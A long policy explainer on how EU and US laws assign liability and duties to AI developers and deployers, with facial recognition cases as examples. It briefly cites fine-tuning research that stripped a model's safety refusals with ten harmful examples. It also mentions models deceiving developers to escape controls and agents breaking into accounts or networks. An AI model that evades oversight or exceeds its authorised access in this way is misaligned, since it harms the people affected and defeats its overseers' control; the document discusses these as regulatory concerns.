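The European Parliament and Council's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) treats software, including AI, as a product. Member states must apply it to products that reach the market or enter service after 8 December 2026. An injured person must prove that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the developer was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires.

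The directive comes close to adopting the argument for one solvent defendant. If several companies are liable under it, the injured person can recover full compensation from any of them, and the company that pays can seek contributions from the others. A contract cannot limit the injured person's rights, so a disclaimer like the one Rite Aid's vendor used would be no defence. The developer must also pay in full even if someone else's mistake contributed to the harm. If defective software flagged the wrong man and a careless guard then broke his arm, the developer would still owe him full compensation.

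It also lets a court order the company to disclose evidence, with protection for trade secrets, once a claimant has made a plausible case. If the company refuses, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can make a similar presumption when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that a defect is likely. The company may try to rebut either presumption. These rules could help a shopper prove a claim much more than a subject access request would.

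Developers can still escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect given the scientific knowledge of the time, although member states may remove this defence in some circumstances. They generally cannot escape liability by arguing that a defect arose after the sale if it came from an update they controlled, or from their failure to provide an update needed for safety. This gives them a strong reason to keep repairing old versions.

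The directive would still not help most people whom shops have wrongly accused. It covers death, personal injury, medically recognised psychological harm, property damage, and the loss of data not used for work. It does not cover humiliation, a lost job offer or a night in a cell unless they lead to one of these harms, and it does not cover financial loss on its own. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) gives the example of an AI agent that uses a customer's bank login. JPMorgan Chase warned in October that customers who hand over their credentials would bear any resulting losses.

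It would be more useful for weapons scanners, because a court assessing a product meant to prevent damage must consider whether the product failed to do so. If a scanner like Evolv's missed a knife in a European school, an injured student could sue the manufacturer even though an attacker held the knife. She would still have to show that the scanner fell short of the safety she was entitled to expect, since no scanner finds everything.

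Deployers mostly fall outside the directive. A shop that buys facial recognition and uses it badly is liable under national law, if at all. The shop counts as a manufacturer if it develops the product for its own use, sells it under its own name, or substantially modifies it and puts it into service. Changing a threshold within the range the vendor allows would probably not count as a substantial modification, because the vendor should have foreseen it.

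Not all member states are ready. The German parliament passed its law in October (*Umfassende Modernisierung des Produkthaftungsrechts*, press release, 2026), but Austria had no government bill before parliament on 4 December (Januschewsky, *Neue Produkthaftung*, 2026). A directive generally cannot bind a private company until a country puts it into national law, so an Austrian injured in January may have to rely on the old rules.

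The European Commission also proposed a separate directive on AI liability in 2022 but withdrew it in 2025. In October 2026, members of the European Parliament argued over whether to revive it. Socialists and Greens want developers to pay for harm as other manufacturers do, while the centre-right's Arba Kokalari said the EU already has a full rulebook in its AI Act (Stanciuc, 2026, *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*). For physical injuries, the new product rules already do much of what the Socialists and Greens want. They leave a gap for harm during testing, because a developer can escape liability by proving that it never put the product on the market or into service. Kim van Sparrentak, a Green member, wants a new law to cover testing too.

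### More than two companies

Considering only "the vendor" and "the shop" leaves out other companies that could have prevented the harm. Facewatch rents a matching program from Amazon, and Digital Barriers is an intermediary between Corsight and Essex Police. In *Understanding Accountability in Algorithmic Supply Chains*, Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023) argue that responsibility for such systems is spread over many firms, each of which can see only a short way along the chain, a limit they call the "accountability horizon". For example, a shop may know Facewatch well but not know who supplied the training photographs.

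People inside these companies may not feel responsible either. David Gray Widder and Dawn Nafus interviewed 27 AI engineers for *Dislocated Accountabilities in the "AI Supply Chain"* (2023). Many thought preventing harm was the job of somebody earlier or later in the chain, or felt unable to do it themselves. Interviews with 27 people can't show how common this attitude is, but it can also make financial sense. In the invented example, when a vendor and its customers split the cost of the harm equally, each side leaves a precaution to the other. Adding more companies makes each share smaller, which makes the problem worse.

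Contracts can leave the wrong company with the loss. Suppose a shop pays a shopper $20,000 in compensation and recovers the money from its AI vendor. The vendor finds that the fault lay in a model it rents from a much larger firm, whose terms cap its liability at $1,000. The vendor must bear the other $19,000, even though it could not have prevented the harm. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organisation, warned in *Allocating Accountability in AI Supply Chains* (2023) that small firms selling to the public may lack the power or access to deal with risks from further up the supply chain.

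The EU directive partly answers this objection. Both the company that sells the finished product and the maker of a defective component are liable to the injured person, who can therefore sue the large firm directly. A component maker can avoid liability by showing that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the instructions it received. The directive also lets a company that builds software into its product agree by contract not to claim from a small software supplier. This protects start-ups from ruinous claims by large customers but weakens their reason to test.

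Some developers have no contract with the deployer. Anyone can download an open-source model, and Chang argues that the publisher is not the agent of an employer who downloads it, because the employer has delegated nothing to the publisher. The EU directive also exempts free and open-source software that developers supply outside commercial activity. A company that builds such a model into a commercial product has to pay for the injuries its defects cause, and cannot recover the money from anyone further up the supply chain.

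## How do the EU and Colorado divide duties for high-stakes systems?

The EU and Colorado have passed laws that assign duties to AI developers and deployers before anyone is harmed, whereas a lawsuit settles who pays afterward. The main duties in both laws have not yet taken effect.

The EU's 2024 AI Act sets its most extensive duties for high-risk systems, which are those with sensitive uses such as biometrics, hiring and policing. A shop's facial recognition would be high-risk because the act lists remote biometric identification, which means recognising people from a distance. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the act as amended this summer.

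### What EU developers must do

The developer, which the act calls the provider, has most of the duties. Before it sells a system, it must work out how the system could harm people's health, safety or rights, including through reasonably foreseeable misuse, and reduce those risks. It must test the system against measures and thresholds set in advance. The training data must suit the places where deployers will use the system and represent the people they will use it on.

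The developer must also write instructions that state how accurate the system is, what could make it less accurate and, "when appropriate", how it performs for particular groups. A vendor in the EU therefore couldn't refuse to say anything about accuracy, as Rite Aid's first vendor did. The act requires an "appropriate level" of accuracy but sets no minimum, and it leaves the European Commission to encourage benchmarks.

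Remote biometric systems must be able to log when someone used them, which watchlist they searched, which image produced each match and who checked it. Developers and deployers must keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. Foodstuffs North Island, by contrast, deletes the picture behind each alert at midnight. Matt Arnold could have used a log that met these requirements to find out whether the software or the staff made the mistake when Sainsbury's refused to serve him. However, the required entries don't include whether a match was correct, so a shop couldn't calculate its false positive rate from a log that meets only the minimum.

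After the sale, the developer must monitor how the system performs and report serious incidents to the authorities. If the developer has reason to think the system breaches the act, it must immediately repair, withdraw, disable or recall the system and tell deployers.

### What EU deployers must do

A deployer must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and have people with the necessary competence, training and authority oversee it. If normal use may endanger people's health, safety or rights, the deployer must stop using the system and tell both the developer and the regulator. Under these rules, Rite Aid, which kept its system running through years of false alerts, would probably have had to switch it off much sooner.

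The deployer must make sure that any input data it controls is relevant and representative. This duty clearly covers pictures from a shop's cameras, but it may not cover watchlist photographs, because the act's rule on logs distinguishes input data from the "reference database" that the system searches. Poor watchlist photographs contributed to false matches at both Rite Aid and Essex Police. A developer can address this by setting a minimum image quality for watchlist photographs in its instructions, which the deployer must follow.

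Most deployers do not have to test the system on their own premises before they use it. The developer may test it in real conditions with a deployer's help or in a laboratory. If the developer tests only in a laboratory, a shop would learn its own error rate only after using the system on real customers. The FTC's order against Rite Aid was stricter because it required the retailer to test in conditions that closely matched its stores.

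Some deployers must assess a system's effects on people's rights before first using it and send the results to the regulator. This applies to public bodies such as police forces, private firms that provide public services, and companies that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance. It would not apply to an ordinary supermarket. The assessment must describe who could be harmed, how staff will oversee the system and how people can complain. In similar cases, the deployer may rely on an assessment by the developer. This is more lenient than the English ruling that South Wales Police could not delegate its duty to check for bias.

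Police who search recorded images for a suspect need authorisation from a judge or a similar authority within 48 hours. They don't need it when they are first identifying a possible suspect from verifiable facts linked to the offence. They may not make a decision "based solely" on the match if it would harm someone legally. Detroit's 2019 policy used almost the same test and did not protect Porcha Woodruff. The EU rule will have the same weakness unless courts or national laws define what other evidence police need.

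### Two people must confirm each match

A deployer may not act on a remote biometric identification until at least two competent, trained people have "separately verified and confirmed" it. Because each person must check the identification separately, a nod between colleagues like the one Warren Rajah saw at Sainsbury's is not enough.

The rule does not require both people to work for the shop. A supplier such as Facewatch could argue that its analyst counts as one and a guard as the other. A corner shop with one employee on duty would need such an arrangement to use the system. But the analyst sees only photographs, so only one person would have seen the customer in person.

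EU or national law may drop the two-person check for policing, migration, border control and asylum if it considers the check disproportionate. A police officer could then make an arrest without anyone else confirming the match, even though a shop could need two people to confirm one before asking a customer to leave. The exception is understandable for an officer alone in a busy street, since a wanted person may disappear before a colleague can look. That reason doesn't apply to a detective searching a database for the thief in an old case. Detroit now requires two examiners and a supervisor for its searches.

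### When a deployer takes on the developer's duties

Under Article 25 of the act, a deployer becomes the provider of a high-risk system, with all of a provider's duties, if it does any of the following:

- puts its own name or trademark on the system, although a contract can divide the duties differently;
- substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk;
- changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

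An employer that used a general chatbot to reject job applicants could easily meet the last condition. It would then have to manage the risks of a model it did not train, and document and test the resulting system. The original developer would no longer count as the provider of that system, but it would have to cooperate. The European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which amended the act, specifies that the original developer must supply adequate technical documents, disclose known limitations and ways the system fails, and give access for testing. The developer can also now be fined for not cooperating.

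The developer doesn't have to cooperate if it has "clearly specified" that nobody may turn its system into a high-risk one. An employer that ignores such a ban would have all the duties and little of the information needed to fulfil them. This seems fair if the developer really tries to stop such uses, but less fair if it knows that customers are screening applicants and keeps taking their money. In that case, a ban in the small print would protect the developer much as the disclaimer may have protected Rite Aid's vendor.

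The act also requires the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and technical access the developer needs. If Facewatch sold its system in the EU, it would need such an agreement with Amazon. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt unless they supply general-purpose models. Developers of those models also have separate duties.

### What changed in 2026

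The amending regulation, 2026/1744, appeared in the EU's official journal on 24 July and took effect three days later, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The high-risk duties had been due to start on 2 August 2026. They now start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring software and facial recognition, and on 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own EU safety rules. Legislators explained that the technical standards and national authorities were not ready, which had made compliance more burdensome than they had expected.

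Many older systems will stay outside the rules for longer. If a developer has lawfully sold even one unit of a system before the start date, it can keep selling the same model without the new duties until it significantly changes the design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, but systems sold to shops have no such deadline. This exemption could discourage improvements. A vendor with a more accurate new version, as Cognitec said it had, might keep selling the old one to shops because the redesigned system would fall under the act.

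The amendment also weakened a training duty. Since February 2025, the act had required developers and deployers to ensure that their staff had sufficient "AI literacy". They now have to "take measures to support" its development but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level. The legislators thought the old duty did not suit every organisation and was especially burdensome for small firms.

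No employer can guarantee what its staff will learn, but an employer could satisfy the new wording by giving guards the kind of short course that Towler and colleagues found ineffective, without ever testing them. The separate duty to appoint competent, trained overseers for high-risk systems remains, but it doesn't start until December 2027.

Another change lets deployers process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias, under safeguards that include deleting the data afterwards. The act previously allowed this only for developers of high-risk systems. An EU retailer would therefore have a legal way to collect the ethnicity data that Foodstuffs lacked, but the amendment doesn't require it to look for bias.

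### Is the EU's division sensible?

The main argument for this division is that each party does what it can. The developer has to manage only the risks that it can reasonably reduce through design or technical information, while the deployer chooses and supervises its own staff. The rules also require the two to exchange some information, as Essex Police and Corsight needed to do. The developer has to disclose what it knows about accuracy, and the deployer has to report problems.

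The EU's legislators said their consultations showed a need for clearer rules and easier compliance. They delayed the duties but kept the basic division between developers and deployers.

A more serious problem is how much depends on instructions the developer writes. A cautious developer could require perfect lighting, recent photographs and an expert to review each alert, and then blame any shop that fell short. The act limits this tactic by making the developer consider what training and experience it can expect deployers to have. But a small shop still has to follow instructions it had no part in writing, and a regulator may not read them until something goes wrong.

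### Colorado's first law never took effect

Colorado's 2024 law was the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, according to the law blog Byte Back (2026). As originally written, it would have given developers and deployers of high-risk systems the same general duty to take reasonable care to protect people from algorithmic discrimination, meaning unlawful discrimination that results from using AI. Deployers would also have had to assess each system's impact every year.

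Under a shared duty of care, neither party can dismiss discrimination as the other's problem. If a vendor knew that its hiring software rejected too many older applicants, it could not leave employers to discover this. But a company cannot be sure in advance how much care a regulator will consider reasonable. The law firm Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the law would drive companies away from Colorado, and describes several years of negotiations between them and supporters of stronger consumer protection.

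The AI developer xAI sued over Colorado's 2024 law in April 2026. The state's attorney general, Phil Weiser, then confirmed that he would not enforce it that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On 14 May, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement for the law, which was due to take effect on 30 June. The law firm Morrison Foerster (2026) calls the replacement a "lighter-touch" regime. Because the 2024 law never took effect, nobody can say whether it would have reduced discrimination or driven companies away.

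### What the replacement requires

Colorado's new law, *Senate Bill 26-189*, takes effect on 1 January 2027. It covers software that materially influences decisions about education, jobs, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. Shop security and policing aren't among these areas, so the law wouldn't cover ordinary shoplifting alerts and police searches.

The developer must give each deployer a description of the system's intended uses, known harmful uses and known limitations, and the kinds of data used to train it, as far as it knows them. It must explain how to use and monitor the system and how a person should review its results. It must also notify deployers of important updates within a reasonable time. Such notices would have been useful to Essex Police, which had to rely on its supplier's word that an update had reduced bias.

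These provisions do not require the developer to test its system. The developer must disclose "known" limitations, and one that never looks for bias will know of few. The repealed duty of reasonable care would have made it harder for a developer to defend not looking.

The deployer must tell people that it uses such software in decisions about them. If a decision goes against someone, the deployer has 30 days to explain it in plain language and describe the software's role. The person can ask the deployer to correct wrong data and to have a human reconsider the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable". The reviewer must be trained, have the authority to overrule the software, and look at the primary evidence without simply defaulting to the software's answer. Those requirements are good, but a company that receives thousands of job applications may well argue that so much care is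 not commercially reasonable.

The table compares the three laws. The duties for wrong results include explaining a decision and letting someone challenge it.

| Duty and party | EU AI Act | Colorado, 2024 (repealed) | Colorado, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Testing: developer | Test before sale and state accuracy | Reasonable care against discrimination | Disclose known limitations |
| Testing: deployer | Check input data; some must assess effects on rights | Reasonable care; yearly impact assessment | No specific duty |
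| Monitoring: developer | Monitor after sale, report serious incidents, correct faults | Report discrimination that it discovers | Notify deployers of important updates |
| Monitoring: deployer | Monitor, keep logs, stop risky use | Review each system yearly for discrimination | Keep records for three years |
| Wrong results: developer | Design the system so that people can override and stop it | Supply information that deployers need | Supply information that deployers need to explain decisions |
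| Wrong results: deployer | Two-person check for remote biometric matches, with exceptions | Give reasons, correct data and offer an appeal | Explain within 30 days, correct data and offer human review |
| Training: developer | Supply instructions and, where appropriate, training | Supply instructions | Supply instructions, including for human review |
| Training: deployer | Appoint competent, trained overseers | No specific duty | Use trained reviewers |

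### Who is liable in Colorado?

The new law also covers lawsuits under the state's existing ban on discrimination. If an AI system materially influenced a decision in one of the listed areas, either the developer or the deployer may be liable, and the court divides the fault between them. The law does not create joint and several liability, though it leaves in place whatever existing law allows, so a victim may be unable to recover a bankrupt company's share from the other company.

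A developer is liable only if the deployer used the system in a way that the developer intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or agreed to by contract. If a developer advertises software for ranking job applicants and the software discriminates against older applicants, the developer can be liable along with the employer. But the developer of a scheduling program can avoid liability if an employer misuses the program to choose whom to hire.

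This distinction is reasonable because a developer can't prepare for every misuse. The test also covers advertising, so a vendor would struggle to promote its product to recruiters while its terms prohibited use in hiring. The EU's AI Act does not settle who is liable for misuse, but it requires developers to plan for misuse they can reasonably foresee. *Senate Bill 26-189* has a weaker requirement, that developers warn deployers about known harmful uses.

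Companies cannot fully undo this division of fault by contract. The new law voids clauses that make one company cover the liability for another's discriminatory acts, so a vendor with more bargaining power can no longer make a small employer pay for discrimination that was the vendor's fault. A clause can still protect a developer if the deployer used the system in an unintended way and the developer supplied the required documents. Companies can also still buy insurance. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) advises companies to review their AI contracts immediately.

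The notice, explanation and documentation duties are harder for individuals to enforce because only the attorney general can sue over them. If he thinks a violation can be fixed, he must usually give the company 60 days to fix it, unless the company broke the law knowingly or repeatedly. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first budget year, assuming the work would need an extra four-tenths of a full-time employee. With so few staff, the department would struggle to check many companies' notices, so it will probably depend on complaints.

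### The lawsuit and the unfinished rules

The xAI case challenges the 2024 law, but the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine warned in May that the case might also delay the replacement (*Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute*, 2026). The case had led to a suspension of enforcement and was still pending on 8 October, according to Mills's *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (2026).

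The legislature left many details to the attorney general, who must adopt rules by 1 January. He published a draft in August and a revised one on 6 October, and his department held a hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that, at the time of the hearing, technology, banking and other business groups complained of conflicts with existing laws and too little time to prepare.

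One dispute is over what a deployer must know about its vendor. Under the August draft, a deployer would break the rules if it could not explain the main reasons for an adverse result. The employment law firm Fisher Phillips concluded that employers could not use a tool whose vendor could not supply those reasons. The FTC took a similar approach to Rite Aid, using the buyer's purchasing power to get information from developers.

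The October draft would presume that a deployer knows where its vendor gets personal data. Jordan Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, argued on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce that a company with many suppliers cannot trace every source. The law's wording partly supports him, since it requires deployers to disclose data sources only to the extent that developers give them the information. But without some presumption of this kind, a deployer would have little reason to ask its vendor. A fairer rule might excuse a deployer that had asked in writing and received no answer, and let the attorney general pursue the vendor instead.

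The other main dispute is over when software has influenced a decision. The October draft presumes influence if the person deciding saw the software's result and reached the same conclusion. Crenshaw objects that this "penalizes accuracy", because a careful reviewer will often agree with a good tool for independent reasons.

Still, the presumption seems justified. Earlier decisions swayed the volunteers in Howard, Rabbitt and Sirotin's experiment, so a recruiter who has seen a score may sincerely but wrongly believe that she ignored it. The draft also lets a company rebut the presumption with evidence of independent review. An employer could produce good evidence by having recruiters record their own judgment before they see the score.

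Consumer groups think the draft is too weak. EPIC, the campaign group that had welcomed the Rite Aid order, called the rules a positive step, but its lawyer Kara Williams told the hearing that many of them would let deployers "continue to avoid responsibility". The attorney general has said he will concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw wants a delay of at least twelve months, a grace period or, at minimum, staged starting dates. If the department cannot grant an extension, he wants it to write the attorney general's promise into the rules. Companies need time to get information from their vendors, but a year's delay would leave rejected applicants waiting until late 2027 or beyond for an explanation. Staged dates seem better because the attorney general could require notices and human review from January and allow longer for tracing data sources,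 which depends most on other companies.

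## What duties are proposed for developers and deployers of general-purpose models?

An employer that needs information from its vendor before Colorado's law takes effect may find that the vendor needs information from the company that trained the underlying model. Many firms that sell hiring software did not train the language model inside it and know little about its data or weaknesses. The model's developer, in turn, does not know whether a customer will use it to rank job applicants, answer patients or write advertisements. Lawmakers have mostly responded by regulating the developer and focusing on dangers that don't depend on any one customer.

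### What the EU requires of model developers

The EU's AI Act has placed separate duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but developers have until August 2027 to comply for models that were already on sale. The European Commission counts a model as general-purpose if its training took more than 10^23 floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic) and it can generate language or turn text into images or video.

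Every such developer must keep up-to-date documentation of the model, adopt a policy on copyright and publish a summary of its training material. It must also give downstream developers documents that give them a good understanding of what the model can and cannot do. An annex to the act lists the minimum contents of these documents, including the tasks the model is meant for, the developer's rules on acceptable use, the formats the model accepts, and the type and origin of its training data. Publishers of free and open-source models are exempt from the documentation duties unless their models are among the most capable.

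The annex does not require model developers to report error rates. A vendor of high-risk software must state how accurate its product is, but the developer of the underlying model need not measure how well the model sorts CVs, or whether it does so equally well for men and women. The hiring firm has to find that out. This is partly reasonable because accuracy depends on how the hiring firm uses the model. But the developer could run a few standard tests on common uses once for all its customers, as NIST does for face recognition algorithms.

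These provisions also give deployers no right to see the documentation on the underlying model. An employer that buys the finished hiring tool must rely on whatever its vendor passes on.

The most capable models carry further duties because of "systemic risks", which the Commission says include threats to safety and fundamental rights and loss of control over the model. The act presumes that a model belongs to this class if its training took more than 10^25 operations. Its developer must:

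- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave;
- assess and reduce systemic risks;
- record serious incidents and report them to the authorities;
- protect the model and the computers it runs on against theft and intrusion.

These duties resemble the testing and monitoring duties in the facial recognition cases, but they concern different harms. If a chatbot wrongly tells one tenant that she has no right to appeal against an eviction, the error is serious for her but probably not a systemic risk.

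### The Code of Practice

The act states these duties in a few paragraphs, and a voluntary Code of Practice fills in the detail. Independent experts drafted the code for the Commission and finished it in July 2025. Developers that sign the code can use it to show that they comply with the act. Those that don't sign have the same legal duties and must show compliance another way. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

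A signatory answers a downstream developer's request for more information within 14 days in ordinary cases. For its most capable models, it writes a safety framework that states which levels of risk it will accept, and it sends the Commission a report on each model before release. It must always examine four risks: help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, help with cyberattacks, harmful manipulation of people, and loss of human control. It must also bring in independent outside evaluators unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or it cannot find anyone qualified.

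The code sets deadlines for a first report of a serious incident, ranging from two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure to 15 days for serious harm to someone's health or rights. A developer can only report incidents it hears about. If a hospital's software gives a patient a dangerous dose, the hospital learns of it first, then perhaps the firm that sold the software. The code has signatories consider information from downstream firms and users, but it cannot bind a hospital that never signed it. Essex Police could at least tell Corsight about a false match through a single intermediary. A model developer with a million customers needs a reporting channel that they know about and have some reason to use.

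### When does a firm that modifies a model become its provider?

Many firms adjust a model before selling it on. They may fine-tune it, which means training it further on their own examples, so that it writes like a lawyer or recognises the codes a hospital uses. Few of these firms could afford to take on all the original developer's duties. But if they took on none, a firm could make a harmless model dangerous and leave the original developer responsible.

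The Commission's answer depends mainly on computing power. A firm becomes the provider of a new model if its changes make a significant difference to the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk, as the law firm CMS explains in *General-purpose AI models*. As a rule of thumb, this happens when

*m* > *C* / 3,

where *C* is the computing power that went into training the original model and *m* is the computing power that went into changing it. The test applies only to downstream firms, according to the law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025). If the original developer trains its own model further, it is still responsible for the same model. A downstream firm that crosses the line has duties only for its modification.

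Very few firms will cross this threshold. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) for each token (a word or piece of a word) of training text. Fine-tuning in the same way leaves the number of parameters unchanged, so the comparison depends only on the amount of text. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, a hiring firm that fine-tunes the model on 100 million tokens of its own records would have to use 50,000 times as much text before it became the provider. The European Commission's *General FAQ* says that modifiers become providers only "in exceptional circumstances".

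Developers tend to keep *C* secret, so a firm often can't know it. Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline* explains that fixed limits apply if the firm can't reasonably estimate it either. For a model with systemic risk, the limit is a third of 10^25 operations, which can be much stricter than the ordinary test. If the original training took 3 × 10^26 operations, a firm that knows this may use up to 10^26 without becoming a provider, while a firm that can neither know nor estimate it may use only a thirtieth of that.

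The test is easy to apply and spares a small firm from documenting a model that somebody else trained, but computing power is a poor measure of danger. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, Qi and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples for less than 20 cents, and it then complied with many harmful requests it had previously refused. Such a change could significantly alter a model's risk while using almost none of the computing power that the rule of thumb requires. The Commission calls the one-third figure indicative, so it could in principle still treat a firm that made such a change as a provider, but a firm that had relied on the figure would have good reason to complain.

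It would be better to add a second condition. A firm that deliberately removes a model's safeguards, or finds that its fine-tuning has weakened them, could be required to test the modified model for the dangers those safeguards were meant to prevent, however little computing power the change took.

A downstream firm that stays below the threshold still takes on the duties for any product it builds the model into, while the original developer keeps the duties for the model, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. If the product screens job applicants, the downstream firm will be the provider of a high-risk system. But if the original developer has clearly excluded the EU market and a downstream firm brings the model into the EU anyway, the model duties pass to that firm, which may have none of the developer's records.

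### American state laws on frontier developers

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws for developers of "frontier" models, the most powerful ones. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, known as SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. Most of its duties apply only to companies with annual revenue above $500 million.

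A large developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, protects its models from theft and uses outside evaluators. Each time it releases a new frontier model, it must publish a report with the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use and a summary of the risk assessments. It has 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the state's emergency office, or 24 hours to alert an appropriate authority if somebody is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for each violation.

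New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it. The amended version, which she signed on 27 March 2026, closely follows California's law, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). It takes effect on 1 January 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a safety framework and file disclosures with the state, according to the law firm Davis Polk. They will have 72 hours to report an incident, a much shorter deadline than California's.

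Illinois followed on 6 July 2026. Levi, Ridgway and colleagues note in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to make large developers hire an independent auditor every year. According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), the audits start in 2028, and the law has rules on auditors' competence and conflicts of interest and on publishing their reports. The FTC's case over Evolv's supposedly independent test suggests that rules on conflicts of interest matter a great deal.

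None of the three laws regulates how businesses use frontier models. They use the word "deploy", but in California's law it means making a model available to others, which the developer does. *From Transparency to Oversight*, a JD Supra article on New York's original text, points out that the text does not regulate deployers or ordinary users as a separate class. The amendments left the law focused on developers. Deployers gain only a published report, also available to the public, that they can read before buying.

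This makes sense for the harms these laws cover. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. A supermarket cannot find out whether the model behind its customer service chatbot would help somebody make a nerve agent, and having every supermarket try would be wasteful when the developer can test for this once.

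However, the definitions exclude nearly everything that went wrong in the facial recognition cases, because a shopper's removal or a single wrongful arrest falls far short of 50 injuries. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, the state laws generally require actual harm, such as death, injury or loss of property, for something to count as a critical safety incident, with an exception for models that deceive their developers to escape controls. Some alarming failures might therefore go unreported, such as a model breaking into another company's network without damaging anything.

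### Three proposals in Congress

Congress has passed no comparable law. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that were under consideration in early December. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models, let the government block dangerous ones, and leave stronger state laws in place.

| | FRONTIER Act (revised) | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act |
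|---|---|---|---|
| Main sponsor | Rep. Lori Trahan, Democrat | Sen. Adam Schiff, Democrat | Reps. Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, Democrats, and Celeste Maloy, Republican |
| Who checks the model | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations | Government evaluators inside the companies |
| Rule before release | No binding federal safety standards | Government approval | The model must meet government standards |
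| Status | Summary of a revised bill, 19 November | Introduced 3 December | Discussion draft |

The FRONTIER Act has changed most. Its first version, which Trahan wrote with the Republican Jay Obernolte, went to two House committees on 23 July with six sponsors, three from each party, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, explained that this version would have overridden new state laws on audits, incident reports and risk disclosures for frontier models but generally left the states in charge of how people deploy and use AI. Congress would therefore have regulated developers while the states regulated deployers, even though the two sets of duties depend on each other. For example, a state that made employers explain automated rejections might have been unable to make the developer disclose what the employers needed to know.

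Trahan's revision drops that restriction on stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it. Trahan announced the revision with a section-by-section summary and promised to release the full text later, according to the Targeted News Service.

The SAFE AI Act would go furthest. Besides the government evaluators, it would let the Commerce Department limit how fast a company's models gain capabilities and require human oversight of its research. In her office's press release, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs called the act "a floor – not a ceiling" for the states. The Commerce Secretary could issue emergency orders to halt a model almost at once, but most of the other measures would start only after 18 months. Hashim and colleagues consider this delay the act's biggest problem.

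The MONITOR Act's approval rule requires a check before anyone relies on the product, as the FTC wanted from Rite Aid. But the approval covers only the model, not what a customer builds with it. A government examiner might find that a model won't help design weapons without learning whether a bank can safely use it to assess loans. Buyers who took the approval as a general seal of quality might test less, as Facewatch's customers might have done when the company put the ICO's logo on its banners.

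The proposals assign almost no duties to deployers. An earlier draft of the FRONTIER Act, from June, left most AI deployers outside its direct scope, according to PYMNTS's *Draft AI Legislation Seeks to Plot a Path Around Political Opposition* (2026). Nothing in the comparison by Hashim and colleagues suggests that the three newer texts give deployers many more duties.

The present Congress ends on 3 January 2027, and every bill it has not passed by then lapses. The sponsors can reintroduce their bills in the new Congress, but they will have to find cosponsors and go through the committees again.

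### Should the developer pay for harm, or be protected?

The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. Its effect would depend largely on whose intention counts. Suppose a shop tells an AI agent to collect unpaid bills "by any means" and the agent breaks into a customer's email account. The developer did not intend this, and the shop may not have either, but the shop gave the reckless instruction. Making only the developer pay would give the shop little reason to word its instructions more carefully. Ferguson, the FTC's chairman, has said nearly the opposite, that companies are responsible for what their agents do. The two positions are compatible if the customer can claim from either company and the companies then divide the loss by fault.

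Two Senate bills from 2025 deal with liability more directly. The AI LEAD Act, from Democrat Dick Durbin and Republican Josh Hawley, would treat AI systems as products. An injured person could sue the developer in federal court over a defective design, a failure to warn or a broken promise about the product. A deployer would take on the developer's liability if it substantially modified the system or deliberately misused it. Developers could not use contract terms to unreasonably limit their liability.

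The RISE Act, proposed by the Republican Cynthia Lummis, would protect developers from civil lawsuits over errors when professionals such as doctors, lawyers or engineers use their systems to serve clients. In return, a developer would have to publish and keep up to date the instructions that shape the model's behaviour and a model card, which describes how the developer trained and tested the model and where the model fails. The protection would not cover reckless or deliberate misconduct.

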